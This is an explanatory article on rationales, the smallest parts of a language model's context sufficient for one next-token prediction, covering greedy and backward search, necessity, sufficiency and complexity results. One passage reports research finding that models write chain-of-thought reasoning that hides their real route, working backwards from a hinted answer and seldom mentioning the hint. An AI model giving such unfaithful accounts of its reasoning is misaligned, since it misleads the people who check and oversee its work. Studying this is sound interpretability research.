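# Rationales as explanations of individual predictions in neural sequence models

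## Predicting the next token, and explaining one prediction

In research on language models, a rationale is a few words from the model's input that explain one prediction. They count as an explanation if the model still makes the same prediction from those words alone. The idea belongs to explainable natural language processing, the study of why systems that handle text produce their outputs. Researchers first developed it for classifiers, which attach one label to a whole text, such as "positive" to a film review. In *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021) extended it to models that produce text piece by piece, where each piece is a prediction with its own explanation.

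### What a sequence model computes

A sequence model reads and predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often with the neighbouring space attached. In English, most tokens are whole words. Words in other languages tend to be split into more tokens. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the German examples "Trägheit" (inertia) and "Energieinhalt" (energy content), which take three tokens each. The model's only input for each prediction is the context, which consists of all the tokens so far, whether a person typed them or the model produced them. The context can run to hundreds of thousands of words.

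The model is a function that takes a context and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can use. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, an imagined model is given the context "So long and thanks for" and returns a probability of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The prediction is the most probable token, here "all".

To write a longer text, the system picks a token, adds it to the context and runs the model again. Models that work this way, from left to right, are called autoregressive. Many systems don't always pick the most probable token but draw at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Such a system would continue with "the" about a third of the time. A rationale, as Vafa and colleagues define it, explains why "all" was the most probable token, but not why a random draw landed on "the", since even the full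 context does not make "the" the most probable token.

Chaining the predictions together gives the probability of a whole text. Let the text be the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, and let $y_{<t}$ stand for all the tokens before position $t$. Then

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_T) = p(y_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}).$$

The formula is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any distribution over texts. The neural network supplies the factors on the right, one conditional probability per position. In the textbook's example, "all" has a probability of 0.44, and "the" has a probability of 0.77 once "all" is in the context, so the continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, point out that anyone who runs a model on their own machine can read these probabilities directly,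 which is harder through a company's chatbot. A translation model has the same structure, except that the context for each factor is the whole source text plus the translation so far.

A text of a thousand tokens involves a thousand predictions, each from a different context. A rationale explains why the model predicted a particular token at a particular position. This is a much narrower question than why the model "wrote this text", which combines all thousand predictions.

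### Explaining one prediction

A local explanation accounts for a single output, while a global explanation describes how a model behaves in general. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, defines local explanations as those that address why the model generated a particular output in response to a particular prompt. Global methods include probing classifiers, small classifiers that researchers train on a network's internal activations to find out what information those activations contain. *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (2025) also classifies circuit tracing, which attempts to follow a computation through the parts of a network, as global, while Shilpika and colleagues put it in a separate level. The boundaries of the classification are slightly imprecise, but rationales are clearly local.

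Vafa and colleagues give three examples of who might want an explanation of a single prediction. A researcher needs to know where a faulty output came from in order to fix the model, and a doctor needs a justification before acting on a diagnostic model's prediction. A company that deploys a language model wants to find biases the model learned from its training data.

A local explanation can suggest that a model is biased, but it cannot establish the bias. Jurafsky and Martin mention a sentence that begins "The professor said that" and continues with "he". If a model predicts "he" from little more than the word "professor", the company has reason to worry. But a bias is a pattern, and establishing a pattern takes explanations of many predictions. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) extracted small sufficient pieces of input for many separate decisions, grouped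 similar pieces into clusters, and used the clusters to infer more general principles of the model's behaviour.

Explanations also differ in when they are introduced. A post hoc explanation is produced after training, by analysing a finished model's predictions. The alternative is to build a model whose structure makes its decisions understandable. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) gives linear models and decision trees as examples of this alternative, and classes most techniques for large language models as post hoc. *Triadic Fusion* warns that post hoc methods often lack faithfulness, meaning that they do not reflect how the model actually reached its prediction, and that transparent designs often sacrifice scale and predictive power.

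The method of Vafa and colleagues is post hoc and needs only the model's output probabilities. Language models learn from texts without gaps, but a rationale leaves out most of the text, so Vafa and colleagues first train the model further on incomplete contexts. Strictly speaking, their rationales explain the retrained model's predictions.

### The Supreme Court example

Their opening example is a news sentence that begins "The Supreme Court on Tuesday rejected a challenge to the" and continues with "constitutionality". The model, GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, uses all ten preceding words to compute its prediction. Which of those words would be enough for the prediction without the others?

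The algorithm of Vafa and colleagues selects four words, "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the". Given only these, GPT-2 still predicts "constitutionality". The other six words are unnecessary. They include "on Tuesday", as expected, since the day of the week has no bearing on what people challenge in court. They also include "rejected", which is less obvious, but a court that upheld the challenge would have been ruling on constitutionality too.

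The algorithm selected three of the four words in the rationale: "Supreme", "Court" and "challenge". The fourth, "the", is included by default. Most sequence models, including GPT-2, compute the next token from their internal representation of the last token in the context, so Vafa and colleagues put that token into every rationale before the search begins. The presence of "the" therefore doesn't show that it gives the model any information about constitutional law.

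In this example, the rationale is roughly what a person would have marked, but it shows only that these four words are enough for the prediction. The remaining words may still have influenced the probability of "constitutionality", and deleting "Court" from the full sentence might not have changed the prediction. Keeping these questions separate requires an exact definition.

### Three things called a rationale

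Anyone who searches the literature for "rationale" will find at least two other things under the same name.

The older one comes from Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, who wanted to train classifiers on fewer examples. Normally a human annotator reads a film review and records whether it is positive or negative. They also had annotators highlight the words and phrases that would persuade someone to see the film, or to stay away. They called each highlighted phrase a rationale, though it did not explain a model. One of their sample rationales for a positive review was "you will enjoy the hell out of American Pie".

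They then made copies of each review, each with one highlighted phrase deleted, and trained the classifier to be less confident in its classification of each copy than of the original. With the largest training set they tried, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. The highlights record what a person thought supported the correct label, and people do not always agree. One annotator marked "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as a reason to call a review positive. Another annotator misjudged the review as negative and marked part of the same passage as a reason.

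The second use is for explanations in prose, or free-text rationales. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, show how they differ from highlights with an exercise in logic. One sentence says that a white race dog "runs on the track", another that a white race dog "runs around his yard", and the correct label is "contradiction". An annotator with a highlighter can only mark words in those two sentences, while one who writes prose can supply the missing fact: "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." This freedom makes free-text rationales attractive, but it also makes them difficult to work with, because the fact about race tracks appears nowhere in the input. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that a researcher can delete highlighted words from the input, or delete everything else, and see what the model then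 predicts, but can't do this with a free-text rationale because it isn't part of the input.

Many models now write out their reasoning before giving an answer. This chain of thought is a free-text rationale, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that it often doesn't record how the model arrived at the answer, though people readily assume it does. They describe a prompt that posed a trigonometry problem and included the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and produced an intermediate value to fit.

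In tests with hints of this kind, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge the objection that such tests can overstate the problem. Still, they found that 21.7% of 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025 made a central claim that depends on the written reasoning being a true account of the computation.

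The model generates its written reasoning as output, token by token, and each token is itself a prediction that someone could ask about. A rationale, by contrast, is a selection from the input. Once the model has written its reasoning, that text becomes part of the context for the answer, so the answer's rationale may include some of its tokens.

Researchers have not settled on a meaning for "rationale". *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) treats it as a common name for explanations in prose, whereas *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) uses it for a subset of the input. *Rationalization for Explainable NLP* (2023), a survey, uses it for both. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg object to the word because it suggests human-like intent, which a set of selected words does not have, and consider "highlights"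 more accurate. The objection is fair, but "highlights" is also ambiguous, since Sun applies "highlight explanations" both to methods that score every token and to those that select a few. The least confusing choice is to use "rationale" alone for the sufficient subset and always write "free-text rationale" for an explanation in prose.

### From annotators' highlights to language models

The sufficient subset developed from annotators' highlights in three steps. First, in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) had the model do the highlighting. One part of their classifier selects words from the text, and another predicts the label from those words alone. They trained it without human highlights, using only a preference for selections that were short, connected and sufficient. For a beer review that awarded five stars for appearance, the selection was "a very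 pleasant ruby red-amber color". Lei and colleagues gave the opacity of neural networks in fields such as medicine as their motive. Shilpika and colleagues instead present rationales as a reaction to the instability of methods that score every token, but this account fits the dates poorly, since LIME, an early and influential scoring method, also appeared in 2016. Carter and colleagues then removed the need for a specially built classifier. Their "sufficient input subsets" method works on any trained model, whether its input is text, images or DNA. It masks most of the input and checks whether the model's score for its original decision stays above a threshold. Finally, in 2021, Vafa and colleagues moved from explaining one decision per text to explaining one decision per token.

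## What makes a subset of the context a rationale

Vafa and colleagues define the best rationale for a predicted token as the smallest part of the context from which the model would predict the same token. Let $y_t$ be the predicted token, let $S$ be a set of positions in the context before it, and let $y_S$ be the tokens at those positions. The best rationale is then

$$\underset{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,t-1\}}{\arg\min}\ |S| \quad \text{such that} \quad \underset{y'}{\arg\max}\ p(y' \mid y_S) = y_t.$$

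Here $|S|$ is the number of positions in $S$, and the condition on the right is that $y_t$ is the most probable token given only $y_S$. Since $S$ contains positions, two occurrences of "the" count as separate candidates. A context of ten tokens has 1,024 subsets and a context of a hundred has more than $10^{30}$, so finding the smallest one that meets the condition takes a search algorithm. The formula also relies on the model giving sensible probabilities when most of the text is missing, which ordinary language models often fail to do.

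Sufficiency is a hard constraint, so a subset that makes some other token the most probable is not a rationale, however short it is. The full context is always sufficient, because it yields $y_t$ by assumption, but readers learn little from an explanation that lists the entire input. The objective is therefore to find the shortest sufficient subset.

Earlier methods for classifiers traded sufficiency off against brevity. For a text $x$ with label $y$, this amounts to minimising $\lambda|S| - \log p(y \mid x_S)$, where $\lambda$ is a penalty for each selected word. Suppose the penalty is 0.5 and the best single word would raise the probability of the label from 0.2 to 0.3. The log probability would rise by only 0.41, which is less than the penalty for selecting the word. Vafa and colleagues point out that this kind of objective sometimes produces empty rationales, so they chose a hard constraint.

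The definition of a rationale does not depend on whether the prediction is correct. If a model continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney", the tokens "capital", "Australia" and "is" may well form a rationale for "Sydney". In one experiment, Vafa and colleagues kept only the prompts that GPT-2 completed correctly, because they held that it only makes sense to rationalise correct predictions. This seems inconsistent with their own example of a researcher who wants to trace a faulty output, and the definition doesn't need the restriction.

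Other definitions do depend on whether the model's answer is correct. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) defines a part of the context as sufficient if the model can answer correctly with little else, and necessary if the answer becomes wrong without it. These definitions suit someone who wants to know which retrieved document supports a correct answer, but they can't explain a wrong one.

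### Sufficient and necessary

A subset is sufficient if the model still makes the original prediction from that subset alone. A token is necessary if removing it from the full context changes the prediction. Passing either test does not guarantee passing the other.

Suppose a model continues "The soup was not hot, it was" with "cold". Without "not", it predicts "delicious", so "not" is necessary. But "not" is not sufficient, because "not" and the final "was" alone give no basis for predicting "cold". Now suppose the context is "Rome was hot. Marco loves Rome. Last summer Marco flew back to" and the prediction is "Rome". Either mention of the city is sufficient together with "flew back to". Neither mention is necessary, because the other remains if one is deleted.

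A prediction may have no necessary words. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes an utterance for which a model's decision stays the same when any single word is removed. Deleting words one at a time would suggest that none of them matter, even though a subset of them is sufficient for the decision.

Trinh and colleagues measured both properties for whole segments of context. They calculated how much the full context improved a model's accuracy over no context. They then measured how much of this gain remained when the model was given only the highest-ranked segments, and how much disappeared when those segments were removed. In one test on Llama 3 8B, the two segments ranked highest by a scoring method called TokenShapley preserved 59% of the gain on their own, but removing them eliminated only 19% of it, evidently because the remaining segments could supply much of the same information.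 With a different method, TracLLM, the single highest-ranked segment preserved 50% of the gain on its own, and removing it eliminated 75%.

A rationale as Vafa and colleagues define it is only guaranteed to be sufficient for the prediction. They blur the distinction between sufficient and necessary when they write of the Supreme Court example that only some of the preceding words "are necessary" for the prediction. Their method never removes individual words from the full sentence, so it can't test whether any of them is necessary.

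### Minimum and minimal

Suppose a model continues "The Eiffel Tower is the pride of the French capital," with "Paris". Suppose also that "Eiffel" alone is enough for this prediction, and that "French" and "capital" are enough together but not separately. The subset containing "French" and "capital" is then minimal, because removing either word makes it insufficient. It is not a minimum rationale, because "Eiffel" is sufficient by itself. Every minimum rationale is minimal, but a minimal rationale can contain many more words than a minimum one.

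The definition requires a minimum subset, which is generally harder to find than a minimal one. Finding it means searching all the minimal subsets for the smallest, as *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) explains. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) call a minimum subset "cardinally-minimal" and a minimal one "subset-minimal". For a general neural network, the number of checks needed to find a cardinally-minimal subset can grow exponentially with the number of input features, but only linearly for a subset-minimal one. Many methods therefore require only a subset-minimal answer. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) tests whether small language models can find sufficient subsets by querying a checker. It accepts any minimal subset as an exact answer and separately reports how much longer the answer is than the shortest one.

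Bassan and colleagues use a stricter sense of "sufficient". They call a subset sufficient only if the prediction stays the same for every possible value of the other features within a fixed range around the original input. In this sense, adding a feature to a sufficient subset can never make it insufficient, because fewer features are then free to vary. So if removing any single feature would make a sufficient subset insufficient, no smaller subset of it is sufficient.

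Vafa and colleagues leave out the other tokens, so this guarantee no longer holds. In the soup example, "The soup was hot, it was" is sufficient for "delicious", but adding "not" makes it insufficient. Carter and colleagues found the same behaviour in an image classifier. As they masked the pixels of a handwritten nine one by one, the classifier's confidence fell below their threshold of 0.7, then rose above it again when far fewer pixels were left. So even if removing any single token makes a subset insufficient, the subset can still contain a smaller sufficient one, which can be found only by removing several tokens at once. Carter and colleagues prove only that their subsets become insufficient when any single feature is removed.

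The stricter sense would suit language poorly if the gaps could contain any words. They could then contain "not", or an instruction to give a different answer, and hardly any short subset would guarantee the same prediction.

### When two predictions count as the same

Suppose a model given its full context assigns a probability of 0.90 to "Tokyo", 0.04 to "Kyoto", 0.03 to "Osaka" and 0.03 to "Nagoya". Given only a subset of that context, it assigns them 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. Is the subset sufficient?

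The subset is a rationale under the rule of Vafa and colleagues, because "Tokyo" is still the most probable token. But the probability of "Tokyo" has fallen from nearly 1 to close to that of a random guess among four cities. The subset explains why "Tokyo" ranked first but leaves most of its original probability unexplained.

Carter and colleagues instead call a subset sufficient if $f(x_S) \geq \tau$, where $f(x)$ is the model's score for its decision and $\tau$ is a threshold they fix in advance. They set $\tau$ to 0.7 for handwritten digits and 0.85 for favourable ratings of a beer's aroma. The subset for "Tokyo" is not sufficient at either value.

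If the scores are probabilities, any threshold above 0.5 also guarantees that the predicted token stays on top. A lower threshold does not, since a token with a probability of 0.35 would pass a threshold of 0.3 even if another token had 0.4. But the full context must also pass the threshold, and with a high threshold it may not. In the textbook example "So long and thanks for", the most probable continuation, "all", has a probability of only 0.44, so the prediction would not qualify for explanation at a threshold of 0.7. Carter and colleagues studied decisions about whole inputs, where high scores are common. In next-token prediction there are often many reasonable continuations, so a single fixed threshold would exclude many ordinary predictions.

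Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, use two further rules. One requires the correct token to come first with a lead of at least 0.2 over the runner-up. "Tokyo" leads by only 0.05, so the subset fails again. The other ignores which token comes first and compares the whole distributions. If $p$ is the distribution given the full context, $q$ the distribution given part of it, and $m$ their average, the Jensen–Shannon distance is

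$$\sqrt{\tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) = \sum_{v} p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{m(v)},$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The distance is zero when the distributions are identical, and Vakilian and colleagues require it to be at most 0.1 or at most 0.2. For the four cities it is about 0.45 with natural logarithms, far over both limits.

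The choice of rule should depend on how the system picks its tokens. If it always picks the most probable token, the user sees "Tokyo" in both cases, and the rule of Vafa and colleagues describes the output exactly. If it samples tokens according to their probabilities, "Tokyo" comes up nine times in ten with the full context but three times in ten with the subset, and it would be odd to call these the same behaviour.

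### Several rationales for one prediction

A context can have more than one smallest sufficient subset. In the example about Marco, either mention of Rome yields a rationale of the same length. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their problem "may have multiple solutions" and require only one. A reader who assumes it is the only one will overestimate how much the prediction depends on those particular words.

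Carter and colleagues instead return a collection of subsets $S_1, \dots, S_K$ that have no features in common. The collection should meet three criteria:

1. Each subset is sufficient, so $f(x_{S_k}) \geq \tau$ for every $k$.
2. No subset contains a smaller one that is also sufficient.
3. The features left over are not sufficient. If $R$ is everything outside the collection, then $f(x_R) < \tau$.

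Their procedure finds one sufficient subset, masks it, and looks for another in what remains. It stops when the remainder no longer supports the decision. Because of this stopping rule, masking all the subsets together always changes the decision, even though no single subset has to be necessary.

Carter and colleagues give the example of a review of a barrel-aged barleywine. The reviewer calls the smell "phenomenal" and then lists vanilla, bourbon, maple syrup, brown sugar, caramel and toffee. A neural network predicted a high aroma rating, and they found three separate subsets of words in the review that were each enough for that prediction. A single rationale would have shown only one of these subsets. Most reviews in their test had only one or two, with a median length of 3.9% of the text, and the DNA sequences they studied generally had one.

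Carter and colleagues also work out what the procedure returns for some simple artificial models. If a model's score is the maximum over several patterns, any one of them is enough, and the procedure returns each as its own subset. If the score is the minimum, all the patterns must be present, and the procedure returns them together in one subset. The number of subsets therefore gives information about how the model combines patterns.

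However, the collection can be incomplete, because its subsets cannot overlap. Suppose a prediction requires "amazing" together with either "aroma" or "smell". The procedure might find "amazing" and "aroma" and mask both. "Smell" is not enough on its own, so the search stops without listing "amazing" and "smell", which would also have been enough. Carter and colleagues accept this to keep the computation manageable and the collection short. *Procedure without Judgment* avoids the problem with a program that lists every minimal subset, including those that overlap.

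### Predictions that need almost no context

After "in spite", nearly any language model will predict "of", and the rationale is probably just "spite". If a model would make the same prediction with no input at all, the definition, taken literally, would select the empty set.

Carter and colleagues replace masked features with average values. If the average input already passes the threshold, their method returns no subset. They argue that the model would reach this default decision for very many inputs, so it is hard to say what in this input was responsible. That seems right, but a user should be able to tell whether the model would have predicted this anyway or the search failed.

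A short rationale can also mean that the model learned the answer in training. If a document states that Canberra is the capital of Australia and a question about the capital follows, the question alone may be sufficient, and the rationale will then omit the sentence that states the answer. Trinh and colleagues give the example of a documentation page that correctly says a certain function works in version 1 of pandas, a programming library. If the model also has this fact in its weights, removing the page doesn't change the prediction, and a method based on removal will rate the page as unimportant.

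A rationale that omits a page supporting the answer would badly mislead someone checking the answer against its sources. Trinh and colleagues adapted four scoring methods to separate evidence in the context from knowledge in the weights, but found that the scores could not separate them. Before interpreting a document's absence from a rationale, it is useful to run the model on the question alone to see whether it can answer without the context.

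### The last token

Rationales for transformers such as GPT-2 always contain the last token of the context, at position $t-1$. In practice, Vafa and colleagues therefore look for the smallest sufficient subset that contains this token, so the empty set is never a candidate.

The usual test of necessity doesn't work for the last token. Without the final "the" in the Supreme Court sentence, the model would be predicting what comes after "challenge to", which is a different prediction. Carter and colleagues also require that rationales for the same prediction share no tokens. In a language model they always share at least the last token, so a collection of rationales would have to make an exception for it.

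In translation, Vafa and colleagues let the rationale include tokens from both the source text and the translation so far. They minimise the total number of tokens, so source and translation tokens count equally.

### How often the most recent words are enough

Vakilian and colleagues restrict the problem to unbroken runs of text that end with the last token. They define the minimal context length as the length of the shortest such run from which the model predicts the correct next token with a lead of at least 0.2. A context of a thousand tokens has only a thousand of these runs, so the search is easy.

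The minimal context length sets an upper limit on the size of the smallest rationale. If the last 96 tokens are sufficient for a prediction, the smallest sufficient subset cannot have more than 96 tokens. But it can have far fewer. Suppose a letter begins "Dear Mrs Okafor" and, a thousand tokens later, ends with "Thank you again, Mrs". The name and the final "Mrs" may be enough for the model to predict "Okafor", while the shortest sufficient run of final tokens covers nearly the whole letter.

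The experiments used three open models with seven to eight billion parameters (Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2) and six collections of text. Three collections contained short documents (news, Wikipedia articles and Reddit stories), cut to their first thousand tokens. The other three contained government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters, with contexts of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens. For each collection, the researchers sampled 100 positions in each of 100 documents and kept those where the model predicted the next token correctly and confidently. They then gradually lengthened the run, starting from 32 tokens, until the model made the same prediction again.

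The last 96 tokens or fewer were enough for 75–80% of the predictions, even in the long documents. The pattern also held in eight languages, computer code, and mathematical and medical texts. Predicting adjectives and adverbs required distant context slightly more often than predicting nouns and verbs.

These figures exclude cases where the model was wrong or unsure, and those might well depend on more of the text. The search starts at 32 tokens, so the figures also can't show how many predictions need only two or three. They do suggest that most rationales for confident, correct predictions could be drawn from the last paragraph or so.

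The picture changes considerably under the rule that compares whole distributions. For Llama 3, Vakilian and colleagues report how often a short run was enough under each rule:

| Text | Length of run | Correct token first, with a lead of 0.2 | Whole distribution close to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government reports | up to 96 tokens | 75.19% | 36.36% |
| News articles | up to 64 tokens | 80.52% | 45.43% |
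| Wikipedia | up to 64 tokens | 78.15% | 31.65% |

A short run of context often preserves the top token but changes the probabilities of the alternatives. When the researchers tightened the limit on the distance from 0.2 to 0.1, many more predictions needed a large part of the context, and some in the shorter texts needed nearly all of it.

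## Searching for the smallest sufficient subset

Brute force always finds a minimum rationale: run the model on every subset of the context, shortest first, and stop at the first sufficient one. The trouble is the number of subsets. A context of 40 tokens has $2^{40}$ of them, about 1.1 trillion. Stopping early helps, but not enough. If the smallest sufficient subset has seven tokens, the search must first rule out all 4.6 million subsets with six tokens or fewer, and it may then have to go through most of those with seven. The number of subsets with up to seven tokens is

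$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{40}{k} = 23{,}242{,}039.$$

A greedy search adds the most helpful token at each step and never removes one. It tries 40 tokens at the first step, 39 at the second and 34 at the seventh, so it needs 259 runs of the model instead of up to 23.2 million. However, it can return more tokens than necessary.

### Why exact search fails

There is probably no efficient exact algorithm that works for every model. Vafa and colleagues note that deciding whether a sufficient subset with at most $k$ tokens exists is NP-hard. An efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem would yield one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

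Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, study classifiers built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. They replace the features outside the subset with fixed values, so checking one subset takes a single run of the network, but they prove that finding the smallest sufficient subset is NP-complete.

Approximation doesn't help in the worst case. Bassan and colleagues show that, for an input with $n$ features and any $\epsilon > 0$, it is NP-hard to get within a factor of $n^{1-\epsilon}$ of the smallest size. The entire input is within a factor of $n$ of the smallest size, so the theorem rules out any guarantee much better than returning the whole input.

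The problem is hard because features interact. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) includes the case of a perceptron, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The problem is easy in this case, because one can rank the features by their contribution and take them from the top until the subset is sufficient. In a network with several layers, no single ranking is enough, because the contribution of one feature depends on which others are present.

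These theorems cover the worst case, which includes networks built to encode a logical puzzle. The search may well be easier for trained language models. Bassan and colleagues say their results don't directly determine how long approximate methods take in practice.

### Greedy rationalization

The algorithm of Vafa and colleagues, greedy rationalization, has three steps:

1. Start with a rationale $S$ that contains only the last token of the context.
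2. Run the model on $S$. If $y_t$ is the most probable next token, stop and return $S$.
3. Otherwise, try adding each remaining token to $S$ in turn. Keep the one that gives $y_t$ the highest probability, and go back to step 2.

In symbols, step 3 adds the position

$$k^* = \underset{k \notin S}{\arg\max}\ p(y_t \mid y_{S \cup \{k\}}).$$

The procedure always ends, since in the worst case it adds every token and arrives at the full context, which is sufficient by assumption.

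Vafa and colleagues illustrate one step with the prediction "bark". The rationale so far contains only "dogs", and the candidates include "The", "loud", "and" and "hungry". The model gives "bark" these probabilities:

| Tokens in the context | Probability of "bark" |
|---|---|
| "loud", "dogs" | 0.41 |
| "hungry", "dogs" | 0.13 |
| "The", "dogs" | 0.04 |
| "and", "dogs" | 0.03 |

The algorithm adds "loud". Whether it then stops depends on the other tokens in the vocabulary. A probability of 0.41 is enough if no other token has more, but not if "run" has 0.45.

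The algorithm therefore chooses tokens by one criterion and stops by another, so it can select an extra token. Suppose that adding "loud" raises the probability of "bark" to 0.41 but that of "run" to 0.45, while adding "hungry" raises "bark" to 0.30 and leaves every other token below 0.20. Adding "hungry" would end the search, but the algorithm would add "loud" and continue. Ranking candidates by the probability of "bark" minus that of the most probable other token would avoid this without extra runs, because each run already returns the probabilities of all tokens.

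In translation, the candidates at each step are the remaining tokens of the source text and of the translation so far. Suppose a model is translating "Der Hund bellt" and has produced "The dog". To explain the next word, "barks", the search starts from "dog" and tries adding each of "The", "Der", "Hund" and "bellt". It will probably choose "bellt", the German for "barks".

The greedy strategy comes from the set cover problem, where the task is to choose as few sets as possible that together contain every item on a list. Always choosing the set with the most missing items gives an answer that is provably not too far from the smallest. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a set never becomes more useful because of the sets already chosen. But a word often becomes more useful when other words have been chosen. For example, "Supreme" may do little to help predict "constitutionality"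 until "Court" is included too. Carter and colleagues consider assumptions of this kind inappropriate for functions learned from data. Greedy rationalization therefore has no guarantee on length, although its rationales averaged only 1.2 times the minimum length in a test where Vafa and colleagues could compute both.

### What greedy search costs

The number of runs is only part of the cost, since a run on three tokens is much cheaper than a run on a thousand. A transformer compares the tokens in its input with each other, which takes on the order of $k^2$ operations for $k$ tokens. At step $k$ of the search, the model runs on about $t$ candidate subsets of $k$ tokens each, where $t$ is the length of the context. For a rationale of $m$ tokens, the total is

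$$\sum_{k=1}^{m} k^2 t = \frac{m(m+1)(2m+1)}{6}\,t = O(m^3 t).$$

Predicting from the full context of $t$ tokens takes on the order of $t^2$ operations. As long as the rationale's size $m$ grows no faster than $t^{1/3}$, the search takes at most a constant multiple of that number. With a context of 1,000 tokens and a rationale of ten, the search takes about 385,000 operations, compared with about a million for one full prediction.

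This comparison is too favourable for contexts of ordinary length. A transformer also processes each token separately, and for a thousand tokens this usually takes more computation than comparing them with each other. The ten steps together process about 55 times as many tokens as one full run. This is still practical, especially because a graphics processor (GPU) can run many candidates in parallel.

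Vafa and colleagues timed the search on short prompts, using GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and a single GPU. The search averaged 0.30 seconds per rationale when the model received only the candidate tokens, and 1.22 seconds when it received the full context with the other tokens masked. Exhaustive search averaged more than 60 seconds, even though they ran it only on prompts whose minimum rationale had six tokens or fewer.

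### Backward selection

Carter and colleagues search in the opposite direction. Their algorithm starts with the full input and masks one feature at a time, always choosing the feature whose removal leaves the model's score highest, until every feature is masked. Then it restores the features in reverse order until the score reaches the threshold $\tau$.

Carter and colleagues' algorithm removes every feature, then adds them back in reverse order until the score reaches the threshold. This finds the smaller set when the score falls below the threshold and recovers as more features are removed, as it did for the handwritten nine. Stopping at the first drop below the threshold would seem simpler, but it would have returned a larger set of pixels for the nine.

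They prove two propositions about the result. The first is that removing any single feature from the returned subset makes it insufficient, and that no smaller subset the algorithm tried was sufficient. Both parts hold because the algorithm keeps the best subset it tries at each size, so if that one is insufficient, the others it tried of that size are too. The second proposition is that masking the whole collection of subsets changes the decision, unless the collection covers the entire input.

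Neither proposition covers subsets that the algorithm never tried, and one of those may be smaller. The first also requires the algorithm to choose features by the same score that decides sufficiency. For the rule of Vafa and colleagues, where the predicted token only has to come first, a suitable score is its lead over the strongest rival,

$$f(y_S) = p(y_t \mid y_S) - \max_{y' \neq y_t} p(y' \mid y_S),$$

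with a threshold of zero. Carter and colleagues point out that a suitable choice of score and threshold can represent any decision in this way.

Backward selection takes much more computation than greedy search when the rationale is short. For an input with $p$ features, it needs $p(p+1)/2$ model runs to find one subset. That is 820 runs for 40 tokens and 500,500 for 1,000. Greedy search finds a ten-token rationale among 1,000 tokens in about 10,000 runs. Backward selection's runs also take longer, because most of the context is still present for much of the search. Carter and colleagues note that a GPU can evaluate all the candidates in a step at once, which reduces the number of successive rounds to $p$.

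In return, they argue, backward selection handles interactions between features better. It evaluates each feature with all the other remaining features present, whereas a search that starts from an empty set may evaluate one feature of an interacting pair without the other.

### When greedy search takes too many tokens

Suppose a model predicts "mustard" from a context that contains "hot", "dog" and "condiment", and that no other word matters. Suppose also that "mustard" comes first only when its probability is above 0.5. The probabilities are:

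| Tokens kept | Probability of "mustard" |
|---|---|
| "hot" alone, or "dog" alone | 0.1 |
| "condiment" alone | 0.3 |
| "condiment" with either "hot" or "dog" | 0.3 |
| "hot" and "dog" | 0.9 |
| all three | 0.9 |

The minimum rationale is "hot" and "dog". Greedy search begins with "condiment" because it gives the highest probability of any single word, 0.3. Adding "hot" or "dog" at the next step doesn't change the probability, so the algorithm picks one arbitrarily, say "hot". Adding "dog" then raises the probability to 0.9, and the search stops with three tokens instead of two.

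Backward selection starts with all three words, "hot", "dog" and "condiment". Removing "condiment" leaves the probability at 0.9, while removing either of the others lowers it to 0.3, so the algorithm removes "condiment" first. It then removes "hot" and "dog" in some order. When it adds them back, one word alone gives a probability of 0.1 and both together give 0.9, so it returns "hot" and "dog" as the smallest sufficient subset.

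A final pruning pass would also correct the greedy result. It tries leaving out each token in the rationale and discards any that the prediction doesn't need. Here it would discard "condiment" and keep the other two. For a rationale of $m$ tokens, one pass takes only $m$ runs on short inputs, which is negligible compared with the search.

*Procedure without Judgment* uses the stricter sense of "sufficient", under which one such pass over all the features finds a minimal subset. When tokens are left out instead, discarding a later token can make an earlier one unnecessary, so the pass has to be repeated until it discards nothing.

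Even then, a smaller sufficient subset may remain inside the rationale, and ruling this out is hard in general. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) proves that, for neural networks, any efficient algorithm for finding truly minimal subsets could also efficiently decide whether a logical formula can be made true, a classic NP-complete problem. This holds even when each masked feature is set to a single fixed value.

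Pruning also can't exchange tokens. If greedy search has found three words that are all needed together, but two different words elsewhere in the context would have been enough, pruning won't find the smaller set.

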